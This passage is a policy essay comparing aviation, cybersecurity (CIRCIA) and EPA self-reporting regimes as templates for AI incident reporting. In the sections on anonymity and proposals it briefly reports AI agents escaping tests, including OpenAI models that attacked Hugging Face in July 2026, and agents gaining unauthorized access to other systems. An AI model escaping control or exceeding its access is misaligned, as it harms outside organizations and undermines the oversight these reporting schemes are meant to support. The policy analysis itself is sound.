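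The FAA started its own reporting program in the spring of 1975. Under the terms in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would discipline nobody for a violation if someone involved reported it in writing within five days, unless it involved an accident, a crime, recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct. The FAA would also keep names secret on request, as far as the law allowed. However, the reports went to the headquarters of the FAA, the same agency that could discipline the people involved.

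According to Connell, the program had received no reports after six months, and the pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them. The FAA turned to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone and employed researchers who studied human error. Billings writes that NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in the first quarter.

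This is the best evidence that pilots cared who received their reports. The waiver of discipline stayed broad until 1979, so softer penalties can't explain the change. However, NASA also promised much firmer secrecy than the FAA had, and the two effects are hard to separate. The figure of zero reports comes from an interview more than forty years later. The FAA and NASA signed their agreement in August 1975, so some pilots may have waited for the new system.

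### One report, step by step

Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* While flying in California, Accascina briefly crossed a corner of restricted airspace after mishearing a controller's instruction to stay out as permission to enter. Another radio call had drowned out part of the message. Nothing serious happened, but the same confusion could cause a collision another day.

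A pilot who wants protection from a penalty has ten days to send NASA a form, which includes an identification strip with the pilot's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date, and a screener checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with the names still attached, and informs the FAA in both cases.

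At least two analysts read each of the other reports. Many of the analysts are active or retired pilots, controllers or mechanics, and they may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then mails the strip back as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts also delete the aircraft's number and the names of people and companies, and they often replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". They record what contributed to the mistake and what kept it from becoming an accident.

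If the hazard looks urgent, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or whoever else can fix it. For example, pilots reported blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar plant in the California desert. NASA issued an alert, the warnings also reached the state's energy commission, and the plant eventually repositioned the mirrors. But NASA makes no formal recommendations. Reynard, a former director of the system, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that its analysts are also not allowed to check a pilot's story with anyone else.

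The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. Most reports are therefore useful mainly as part of a pattern. Researchers can look for these patterns in the database, and pilots can read about them in a monthly newsletter.

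NASA runs the reporting system independently of the FAA's enforcers but relies on the FAA to fund it. Connell said in 2018 that this funding had been flat since 1997. Over that period, the number of reports roughly tripled, from 32,000 a year to 94,000.

### What the law promises a pilot

The use restriction is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25. It bars the FAA from using reports sent to NASA, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except information about accidents or crimes. Because the ban covers derived information, the FAA can't use a pilot's report to find other evidence, as the EU's AI Office could do after a frank conversation with a developer. Doing so would be hard anyway, because NASA never gives the FAA the pilot's name.

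The FAA may still learn about a violation in some other way, such as from radar, and open a case. The pilot can then ask it to waive the penalty. According to the current version of Advisory Circular 00-46, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will record the violation but impose no fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
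- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report, so the FAA can confirm this without reading the report. A pilot who deliberately broke a rule loses the waiver. Even then, the FAA must prove its case from evidence other than the report, unless the act was also a crime or led to an accident.

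The FAA narrowed the waiver to roughly these terms in 1979, after a dispute over whether people who filed reports should escape punishment at all. Reynard thinks keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. Reynard also thinks such a system could start without a waiver of penalties, but not without the restriction on using the reports. If that is right, a legislature could allow penalties for violations discovered independently of a developer's reports and still preserve much of the developer's candor.

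### An investigator that cannot regulate

Aviation has a second separation, between the FAA and the NTSB. The board investigates accidents, decides on their probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't write rules or punish anyone. Federal law bars the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. *Use of reports*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the board's staff cite their own factual reports when they testify, but not the board's report. A jury can therefore hear the facts investigators collected, but not the board's finding of probable cause.

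The board has long said that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. This average covers many years and all kinds of transport, and it gives little information about how long the changes took or how important the rejected recommendations were.

In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB blamed the FAA for allowing helicopters to fly close to the airport without safeguards to keep them apart from airplanes, and for failing to review data and act on earlier recommendations. It issued 50 recommendations (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). By September 2026 it had rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*).

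One of the disputed recommendations concerns ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts and can warn pilots of nearby traffic. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The FAA has not agreed to require it. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said it could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. By then, the House and Senate had passed different safety bills.

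The NTSB's independence clearly helped here, since an office inside the FAA would have found it much harder to blame the FAA for 67 deaths. Britain's AI Security Institute had no outside investigator with legal powers when its own test went wrong in July 2026. But the NTSB could not make the FAA accept its advice. In both 1974 and 2025 the FAA had failed to act on warnings or data it already had, and protecting people who report hazards does not help much if the regulator ignores their reports.

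### The FAA at the table

Airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), in which the regulator does see the reports. Employees report mistakes to a committee that usually has one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA. The committee seeks a consensus on what to do, and the FAA promises limited immunity from discipline. More than 500 aviation organizations have signed agreements with the FAA for these programs, according to Air Facts Journal. One program for charter operators received 2,079 reports in 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*.

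So people will admit mistakes when an enforcer is present, at least under certain conditions. Employees know the terms in advance because the parties have signed an agreement, and where there is a union, it has a say in each case. Employees can also report the same mistake to NASA, so they don't depend entirely on the committee's goodwill. A developer in one of the EU AI Office's dialogues has no comparable agreement and no ally on the deciding body.

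NASA's *ASRS*, which makes the case for NASA's own model, points out some weaknesses of the airline programs. Employees may hold back because of legal and financial liability, and an airline may suppress a report that makes it look bad. Other airlines also learn nothing unless the first one shares its data, which was the problem in 1974. (Most of the airline programs do support sharing data with NASA.)

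Two further programs resemble AI regulation more closely because they involve companies instead of individual employees. In the first, airlines analyze recorded flight data under FAA-approved plans. According to the Department of Transportation, the FAA may not use the data against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts, but the airline must send the FAA aggregate data to monitor trends. A similar rule for AI might let an agency see how often models misbehave in internal tests without opening an enforcement case over each failure.

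In the second, a company that reports its own violation to the FAA can avoid a penalty if it reports before the FAA finds out and meets certain terms. Southwest Airlines tried to use the program after failing to follow safety directives on its Boeing 737s, but whistleblowers at the FAA had already reported the problem, according to AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58*. The deadline gives companies a reason to report early, an incentive that economists have modeled in environmental law.

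### Has separation made flying safer?

Nobody has measured how many accidents the NASA system has prevented. NASA calls the number "unknowable", and Reynard wrote that it is "impossible to document a non-event". Flying became much safer over the same fifty years, but engines, navigation, training and collision warnings improved too.

Counting reports can't settle the question. If NASA receives twice as many reports about near misses on runways as it did the year before, the cause may be more near misses, more flights, or only more pilots who have heard about the waiver. People who choose to report also differ from those who don't. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent in 53% of the reports and mechanics only 3%, but this doesn't show that mechanics make few mistakes. NASA warns against treating the reports as a representative sample.

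There is better evidence that the system produces useful information. About 42% of reports don't involve a violation, Connell said, so many people write without needing protection from a penalty. In the system's first quarter of operation, NASA sent 130 alerts and got 108 replies, and the recipients were taking action on 70 of them. NASA also traces several safety practices partly to pilots' reports, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions during critical parts of a flight. These examples show that the reports influenced decisions, but not how many of the same reports a trusted program inside the FAA would have received.

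Reports of wildlife collisions suggest that the enforcer's presence matters mainly when the reporter might be at fault. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA's own systems, and few pilots expect to lose their license over such a collision. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems meant for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each goal.

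In European aviation, by contrast, EU Regulation No 376/2014 makes some reports compulsory but limits punishment for honest mistakes and requires names to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites it as proof that a duty to report can coexist with protection for the reporter, and suggests a similar approach for serious incidents under the EU's AI Act. The EU could do this without creating a second agency, but it would have to limit what the AI Office could do with the reports.

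### A few developers instead of thousands of pilots

Anonymity is the hardest part of the aviation system to copy. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but the American testing center has agreements with only five leading AI developers. If a report said that a developer's model had escaped from a test and attacked a company that hosts AI models, people in the industry would know the developer was OpenAI even if its name were deleted. Removing the technical details that identify the model might also make the report useless.

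The waiver would also fit AI badly. It covers a person's inadvertent mistake, while a weak safeguard in a released model usually results from a decision that many people made and reviewed. The five-year condition makes sense for a pilot, but a developer with thousands of staff and several new models a year might never meet it. And aviation's protections exclude accidents, so a similar rule for AI might not cover the incidents governments most want to hear about, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

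The FAA also gives up fairly little by not using pilots' reports in enforcement, since radar and other records reveal many violations. In a reply to Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores pointed out that AI has no equivalent to these records, and that the public knew nothing about several escaped agents until the developers chose to speak. An AI regulator that promised not to use developers' reports might have no other evidence, so it would need its own sources, such as reports from victims of attacks or a legal right to test models.

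Another difficulty is that the FAA promises only not to punish pilots for what they report. It can still change a procedure or order a repair because of a report. That promise removes most of what a pilot has to fear, but a developer may worry much more about losing a product than about paying a fine. In June 2026, after Amazon told officials about a weakness, Anthropic lost two models worldwide to a government order, without being accused of any offense that carried a fine. A rule like the FAA's would not have helped Anthropic if the government had called its order a safety measure. Forbidding such orders as well would prevent the government from acting on an urgent danger.

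The model fits individual employees better than companies. The leading developers employ thousands of engineers and safety researchers, some of whom see near misses that their managers never report. But an engineer is more likely to fear being fired than being fined, so the protection would have to bind the employer. According to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill might not cover contractors who test models. A whistleblower law also mostly helps people who accuse their employer, whereas NASA collects much of its information from pilots describing their own errors.

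### Proposals for AI incidents

The most developed proposal is a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), published in August 2026 by an industry coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Members would report certain incidents and near misses involving AI agents, including any unauthorized access to another organization's systems. They would do so even if they had believed that the agent was in a simulation. They would send a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The British institute's accident in July would probably have been covered by these rules.

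The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example but wrongly describes it as a way to analyze "flight accidents", which the system excludes. An Nvidia executive told Axios that software recording everything an agent does would be like a flight recorder, which accident investigators such as the NTSB use more than NASA's analysts do. SAFE would collect confidential reports, as NASA does, and preserve technical evidence, as the NTSB does. This combination may suit AI, because logs can reveal more than an engineer remembers. But detailed logs are also useful in court, and SAFE offers its members no legal protection for what they disclose.

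SAFE also has no equivalent of NASA. The participating organizations would run the exchange, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina, who supports the idea, wants public institutions to have a role and the lessons to be public by default, with exceptions that outsiders can review.

Other proposals would give governments a larger role. The Federation of American Scientists published a plan for a voluntary federal reporting hub for AI, partly inspired by NASA's system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the system as an example of confidential reporting. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should separate AI incident reports from liability and create independent investigators, as aviation has done.

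A testing institute could receive such reports, since it has the expertise and can't fine anyone. But NASA is more independent of the FAA than CAISI is of the export enforcers at the Commerce Department. NASA's head does not answer to the transportation secretary, and a published regulation restricts what the FAA may do with the reports. CAISI has neither safeguard. If Congress wanted CAISI to take on NASA's role, it would need at least to write such a rule, and probably to move the center out of the department.

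## The US cybersecurity agency: a voluntary partner given mandatory reporting

American aviation gets people to report their mistakes by promising not to use the reports against them. Congress made a similar promise in 2022, when it ordered companies that run essential services to report serious cyberattacks. Regulators may not use those reports against the companies, but the protection does not cover answers that officials have to obtain by subpoena. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, not to be confused with the AI testing center CAISI), which had until then relied almost entirely on companies' voluntary cooperation. More than four years later, the duty to report has not taken effect.

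### Help without orders

CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and helps protect "critical infrastructure", which covers 16 sectors, including energy, water, health care and banking. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and CISA generally can't order them to fix a weakness, so it offers them help. It runs free scans of their internet-facing systems for known flaws, assesses their defenses and warns one company about attacks it has seen at another. A company that accepts a scan shows the government where it is vulnerable, much as OpenAI does when it gives British testers a model with fewer safeguards.

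The agency has some experience as a regulator. A CISA program regulated security at high-risk chemical plants for 16 years, until the program's legal authority expired in July 2023, according to CISA's proposed reporting rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). Federal civilian agencies must also report incidents to CISA within an hour of discovering them. But private companies mostly dealt with CISA voluntarily.

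Two older laws encouraged companies to share information. Under the first, the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information*, a company can label what it submits as voluntary, and the public then can't obtain it through a freedom of information request. The second, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets companies share technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious file or a hacker's internet address, without risking an antitrust case. The U.S. Code also bars state and local governments from using these signs to regulate a company's "lawful activity", and a similar clause applies to federal agencies.

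The word "lawful" limits that protection. A company could safely pass on a hacker's address, but it was less sure of protection if it also admitted that the hacker got in because the company had broken a security rule. The 2015 law also did not require anyone to report an attack.

### What the government could not see

Two attacks convinced many in Congress that voluntary sharing was not enough. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which many companies and federal agencies used. The next year, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces mandatory reporting to concerns raised by these attacks.

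A Senate committee complained in 2021 that "no one U.S. Government agency has visibility into all cyber-attacks" on critical infrastructure. By CISA's count, the federal government already had more than three dozen reporting rules, but they required reports to different agencies for different purposes. Nuclear plants reported to the nuclear regulator and banks to bank regulators, and no agency had the job of combining the information.

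Voluntary reports also give a distorted picture. In its proposal, CISA cited its earlier finding that data from limited samples chosen for convenience can't support conclusions about companies in general. NASA warns of the same problem with pilots' reports. Mandatory reporting would reduce this distortion if most companies complied and recognized which attacks they had to report.

### Report, request, subpoena

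President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on 15 March 2022. Congress set the main deadlines but left CISA to define which companies and incidents the law covers. CISA proposed to cover any organization in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too big to count as a small business, and smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector.

Under the proposal, an incident would be serious enough to report if it did any of the following:

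- caused a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems;
- seriously affected the safety and resilience of its operations;
- disrupted its ability to do business;
- let someone into its systems or private data through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider.

A brief website outage would not usually qualify, though it might for an email provider whose customers depend on the site.

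Suppose a hospital group finds ransomware on its systems on a Monday morning and quickly realizes that the attack is serious. It must tell CISA within 72 hours of realizing this, by Thursday morning. If it pays the hackers, it must report the payment within 24 hours. It must also send updates when it learns something substantially new and, under the proposal, keep logs and other evidence for at least two years.

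If the hospital doesn't report the attack, CISA may still learn of it from the press or another agency. It can then ask the hospital for information. If CISA has no adequate answer after 72 hours, its director can issue a subpoena but can't delegate that decision. If the hospital ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can ask a federal court to enforce it. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

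The law sets no fine for missing the original deadline. CISA's proposal provides for measures against federal contractors, including suspending them or barring them from future contracts. Deliberately lying in a report could be a crime. For most companies, the main consequence of not reporting would be losing the law's protection.

### How a company loses its protection

The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* contains the central protection. It bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information they obtained "solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate or penalize a company. Nobody can use the report as evidence in court, or obtain drafts that the company wrote only to prepare it. Filing a report can't itself be grounds for a lawsuit, and the public can't get the report through a freedom of information request.

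This protection is stronger than the 2015 law's in one respect, because it isn't limited to lawful activity. If the hospital told CISA that it had ignored a required security update, its regulator could not base a fine on that report.

The hospital would not lose the protection just by missing the deadline, because the U.S. Code gives a company's answer to CISA's first request the same protection as a report. CISA can issue a subpoena only after the company has failed to answer that request adequately. If the answers to the subpoena suggest grounds for a regulatory penalty or a prosecution, the director may pass them to the attorney general or the relevant regulator, who may use them.

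| How officials get the information | Can a regulator use it against the company? |
|---|---|
| Required or voluntary report to CISA | Generally no |
| Answer to CISA's first request | Generally no |
| Answer to a subpoena | Yes, if CISA's director passes it on |
| Separate report to the company's own regulator | Yes, as far as CIRCIA is concerned |

The order of these steps gives companies a reason to report an attack late rather than hide it. CISA interprets the law as letting it question companies about incomplete reports as well as missing ones, so a company that sends a vague report also risks a subpoena. Under the proposal, CISA would treat anything the company later told it about the incident as part of the response to the subpoena, though the director would take the company's cooperation into account.

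The protection has large gaps, mostly because of the word "solely". CIRCIA does not limit other agencies' powers, so the hospital may still have to notify health officials of a data breach, who can then investigate based on that notice. Officials can also use a report to prosecute "an offense arising out of a cyber incident". Congress presumably meant the hackers, but the wording does not exclude the company that filed the report.

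CIRCIA is also less explicit than the aviation rule about using a report to find other evidence. The FAA may not use information derived from a pilot's report. CIRCIA has no such wording, but it lets federal officials use reports only for listed purposes, such as identifying threats and preventing serious harm. A company could argue that looking for grounds to fine it is not one of those purposes.

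Companies want to file one report instead of several, but those that do may give up the protection from penalties that they also want. Under another exception, the bar on regulatory use does not apply to an agency that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. CIRCIA also lets a company report only to its regulator if the regulator's rules are similar enough and the regulator has an agreement to share the report with CISA, but the regulator then has the information directly.

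### Four years of rule-making

CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024. The agency estimated that the rule would affect 316,244 organizations, which would file 210,525 reports by 2033, or about two reports for every three organizations. It put the cost from 2023 to 2033 at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion.

Industry's share of the cost averages about $4,400 per organization over 11 years. CISA expected the largest part to come from learning what the rule required, and the next largest from storing evidence. Costs vary widely between companies, but the average suggests that cost is not the most serious objection to the rule.

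Congress gave CISA until October 2025 to finish the reporting rule. In August 2025 the agency moved its target to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). It planned online meetings with industry for March and April 2026 but had to postpone them until June because its parent department's funding lapsed, which made further delay likely (Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026)).

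CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the review was still open on 10 November. The review can take 90 days, which would be until the end of December, and a major rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication. Companies are therefore unlikely to have to report before 2027. The final text was not public when the review began, so it isn't clear how much CISA has changed the rule since 2024.

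### Industry's objections

Complaints were fairly consistent across the hundreds of comments on the proposal and the June meetings. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many speakers wanted CISA to stop using company size to decide who must report. Under that test, a large company in one of the 16 sectors might have to report an attack on a system unrelated to essential services. Several speakers expected CISA to receive so many minor reports that it would struggle to find the important ones.

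CISA argued in 2024 that its definition was strict enough to exclude routine incidents. Its estimate of about 210,000 reports over the whole period gives this some support, since a large agency could probably handle that number. But the estimate assumes that companies report only what they have to. A cautious lawyer who isn't sure whether an incident qualifies will probably advise reporting it, because an unnecessary report is protected, while failing to report a qualifying incident can lead to a subpoena.

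Companies also worried about the security of the reports. A collection of reports describing companies' networks, defenses and unrepaired weaknesses would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The law requires CISA to protect the reports to at least a "moderate" federal security standard, and officials at the June meetings seemed willing to ask for less detail. The same concern would apply equally to an AI testing institute that collected developers' unpublished vulnerabilities, and limiting how regulators could use the information would not address it.

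When CISA asked for views in 2022, before writing its proposal, some companies urged it to remember that those reporting were victims of an attack. They wanted CISA to focus on working with companies and not to penalize those that reported in good faith. The law's protections meet much of that request, but companies still have to trust several layers of government to respect those protections.

CISA has promised to coordinate with other agencies on duplicate reporting but has not committed to accepting more of their reports in place of its own. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

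### A weaker partner

While CISA prepared to receive mandatory reports, it was losing much of what had made it a useful partner. In its 2025 budget request, it had asked for $116 million and 122 more full-time staff to run the reporting program (King & Spalding, *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*). It then lost about a third of its workforce. By September 2026, it was about to fill hundreds of vacancies (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). New staff can process reports, but companies may take longer to trust people they have never worked with.

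In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security also abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the main forum where officials and companies could discuss threats in private. Federal law normally requires such advisory groups to meet in public. Congress had named the council in CIRCIA as a way to explain the new reporting duty to companies. Geller reports that in September 2026 CISA was setting up a new structure for working with industry.

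The 2015 information-sharing law also became unreliable. It expired on 1 October 2025, and six weeks later Congress renewed it only until 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have extended it through fiscal year 2035. Roll Call reported at the time that political objections to CISA were one reason a long-term renewal was delayed. Companies deciding whether to build a system for sharing threat data have to consider whether the law will still protect them when the system is ready.

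### Has cooperation suffered?

There is too little evidence to show whether mandatory reporting damages voluntary cooperation, mainly because mandatory reporting hasn't started. CISA still encourages companies to report voluntarily, and in November 2026 it introduced a more detailed form for doing so. Companies lobbied over the rule at the June meetings, but that is very different from admitting a security failure.

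Even a clear fall in voluntary reports since 2022 would be hard to interpret. Companies might be waiting for the final rule, or they might have lost their contacts at CISA, their private forum or their confidence in the 2015 law. These changes all came within about 18 months. Comparing sectors that already had to report attacks with those that did not might separate some of the causes, but the staff cuts and the lapse in the law affected both groups.

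Cooperation could survive, because CIRCIA gives voluntary reports the same protection as required ones, including any extra detail that a company adds to a required report, and because CISA can't fine a company for the poor security that a report reveals. CISA has gained the power to demand information without becoming the regulator that would punish the company. This is one intermediate design open to a legislature that wants to strengthen an AI testing institute.

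Once the rule takes effect, CISA must publish each year how many requests for information and subpoenas it has issued. Many subpoenas would suggest that companies were resisting, but a low number could mean either that companies were reporting honestly or that CISA was missing the attacks they hid.

### Attacks by AI agents

CIRCIA could give the government information about AI without relying on developers to provide it. If the final rule covers companies like Hugging Face, the victim of an attack like the one by OpenAI's models in July 2026 will have to report it within 72 hours. The developer probably won't have to report it, because the proposed duty falls on the company that suffers the incident.

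Extending the same protection to developers would be harder to justify. CIRCIA mostly protects companies that someone else has attacked, while a developer whose agent escapes may have caused the harm by being careless. A legislature could still borrow from CIRCIA by giving some protection to a developer that reports promptly and none to one that waits for a subpoena. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the 72-hour deadline but not the protection.

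CISA could also help with AI testing without receiving any incident reports. A month before President Trump's June order on voluntary testing, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed that CAISI test new models two or three weeks before release and tell CISA about any dangerous hacking skills. If CISA's director found that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the agency could use an emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others find and fix their weaknesses. Developers would have less to fear from CAISI sharing its test results with an agency that helps potential victims than from a referral to an enforcer.

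Ball and Frazier still thought developers might stop cooperating if CISA did not handle their information as carefully as it handles reports of software flaws from outside researchers. A leak could embarrass a developer or help hackers even if no regulator used the information.

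## Environmental law: firms that report violations to the body that can fine them

The aviation and cybersecurity rules both limit what enforcers can do with reports, on the theory that people keep quiet when a report could bring a penalty. Under American environmental law, by contrast, companies that have broken pollution rules report themselves to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which inspects them, fines them and helps to prosecute the worst offenders. In return, EPA fines them much less than it would if it had caught them.

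### The Audit Policy

The discount comes from EPA's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995. Fines under environmental law generally have two parts. One reflects how serious the violation was, and the other takes back the money that the company saved by not complying. EPA waives the whole of the first part, though it may still collect the second, if the company meets nine conditions. The company must:

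- find the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system;
- find it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already requires;
- disclose it in writing within 21 days;
- do so before EPA or another regulator would probably have found it;
- correct it within 60 days, in most cases;
- prevent it from happening again;
- have no closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years, or pattern of them across its facilities in the past five;
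- not have caused serious actual harm or a possible imminent danger, or broken an existing order or settlement; and
- cooperate with EPA.

A company that finds a violation by chance instead of through an audit, but meets the other conditions, still gets 75% off the first part of the penalty. EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the relevant conditions, and not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations. A company can therefore report a violation without handing over its full audit report.

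Suppose an audit on 1 March reveals that a chemical plant failed to report some toxic emissions. The company has until 22 March to tell EPA through an online portal and until 30 April to correct the failure. Both deadlines run from the day any employee or agent has good reason to think there may be a violation. The first version of the policy allowed only ten days to disclose a violation. Companies missed that deadline in 53 of the first 274 disclosures, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, and about half of the late ones met every other condition. EPA (2000) therefore extended the deadline to 21 days.

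If an AI regulator copied these terms, they would exclude many of the problems it wanted firms to report. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so a weakness found in a required evaluation would fail the second condition. The exclusion for serious harm would raise the same problem as aviation's exclusion of accidents.

A program that reduces penalties for firms that report their own violations also needs staff to check the disclosures. In June 2022, EPA's inspector general found that the agency lacked adequate controls for checking whether electronic disclosures qualified or for identifying crimes and imminent hazards among them, according to Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*.

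### The price of confessing

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard economic account of self-reporting programs. A company that has broken a rule can report the violation and pay a reduced penalty, r. If it stays silent, the enforcer may still find out, with probability p, and impose the full fine, F. Silence therefore costs the company p × F on average, so the company reports only if r is less than p × F.

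If a company faces a full fine of $100 million and a 10% chance of detection, not reporting costs it $10 million on average, so it reports only if the reduced penalty for reporting is under $10 million. If the chance of detection rises to 40%, that limit rises to $40 million. An agency that wants more reports can offer a bigger discount or hire more inspectors.

EPA's 75% discount would reduce this fine to $25 million, assuming that all of it reflects the seriousness of the violation. That is low enough to persuade the company to report if its chance of detection is 40%, but not if it is 10%. At 10%, the company would do better by staying silent even with the full waiver if $15 million of the fine represents money it saved by breaking the rule and EPA insists on collecting that amount.

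Kaplow and Shavell show that discounts for companies that report their own violations need not encourage more violations. If the agency sets the reduced fine, r, equal to p × F, the chance of being caught times the full fine, breaking the rule costs the same on average as it did before, so the same companies break it. But the agency no longer has to investigate those that confess, and a company that dislikes risk can pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger one. Early reports can also limit the damage, for example from a toxic spill.

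Reducing the penalty for self-reported violations well below the expected fine, p × F, weakens deterrence. EPA's full waiver looks generous by that standard, but a company that reports a violation must also pay for repairs, and it can't get the waiver for the same violation every year because repeat violations are excluded.

In 1994 Kaplow and Shavell thought that most discounts for self-reporting were too small, given how often violators escaped punishment. They also noted that some companies underestimate the risk of detection, some don't know that they have broken a rule, and some know that detection is unlikely. The last group is a serious problem for an enforcer, because companies have the least reason to report the violations that the enforcer is least likely to find.

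### Who reports, and what happens next

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Many involved paperwork, such as missing emissions reports or badly labeled hazardous materials, but others were more serious, such as failing to install required pollution controls. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) cite earlier research, including their own, that found facilities were more likely to disclose after regulators had inspected or taken action against them. That fits the model, since recent attention from inspectors makes detection seem more likely. The evidence is mixed, however, and a study of corporate crime found no sign that inspections or enforcement actions increased companies' use of the policy.

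Toffel and Short then asked whether disclosing a violation predicts better behavior. Using EPA records on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, they matched each facility that had disclosed with others in the same industry that had not. The matched facilities had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two preceding years. The sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. Toffel and Short compared how the two groups changed afterwards.

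The study measured environmental performance by counting releases of toxic chemicals outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer of these releases than expected based on the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year, compared with an earlier average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected these facilities 17% less often.

Nearly all of the improvement came from facilities with clean records, meaning no violations or enforcement actions in the year they disclosed or the two years before. Their accidental releases fell by 23%, and so did their inspections. Among facilities with worse records, releases fell by only 7%, which could easily be chance, and inspections did not detectably change. A regulator therefore can't assume that a company with a bad record has reformed because it disclosed a violation.

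Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. A new plant manager who takes pollution seriously might both report old violations and replace leaking tanks, and the replacement would then look like an effect of the reporting. The contrast between good and bad records is also statistically weak for accidental releases, though stronger for inspections. The facilities also report their own releases, which probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was, because a company that has begun to audit itself should notice and report more accidents.

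The journal version, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), concludes that firms that disclosed violations improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance, and that the lighter scrutiny they received was justified. Other researchers have found less benefit. In the chemical industry, facilities that used the policy had similar emissions trends afterwards to those that did not, and formal enforcement actions were the best predictor of reductions. Among hazardous waste producers in Michigan, environmental auditing made no significant difference to long-term compliance. These studies cover different industries and kinds of pollution, so they don't directly contradict Toffel and Short, but they are a reason not to expect the same gains everywhere.

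### The policy today

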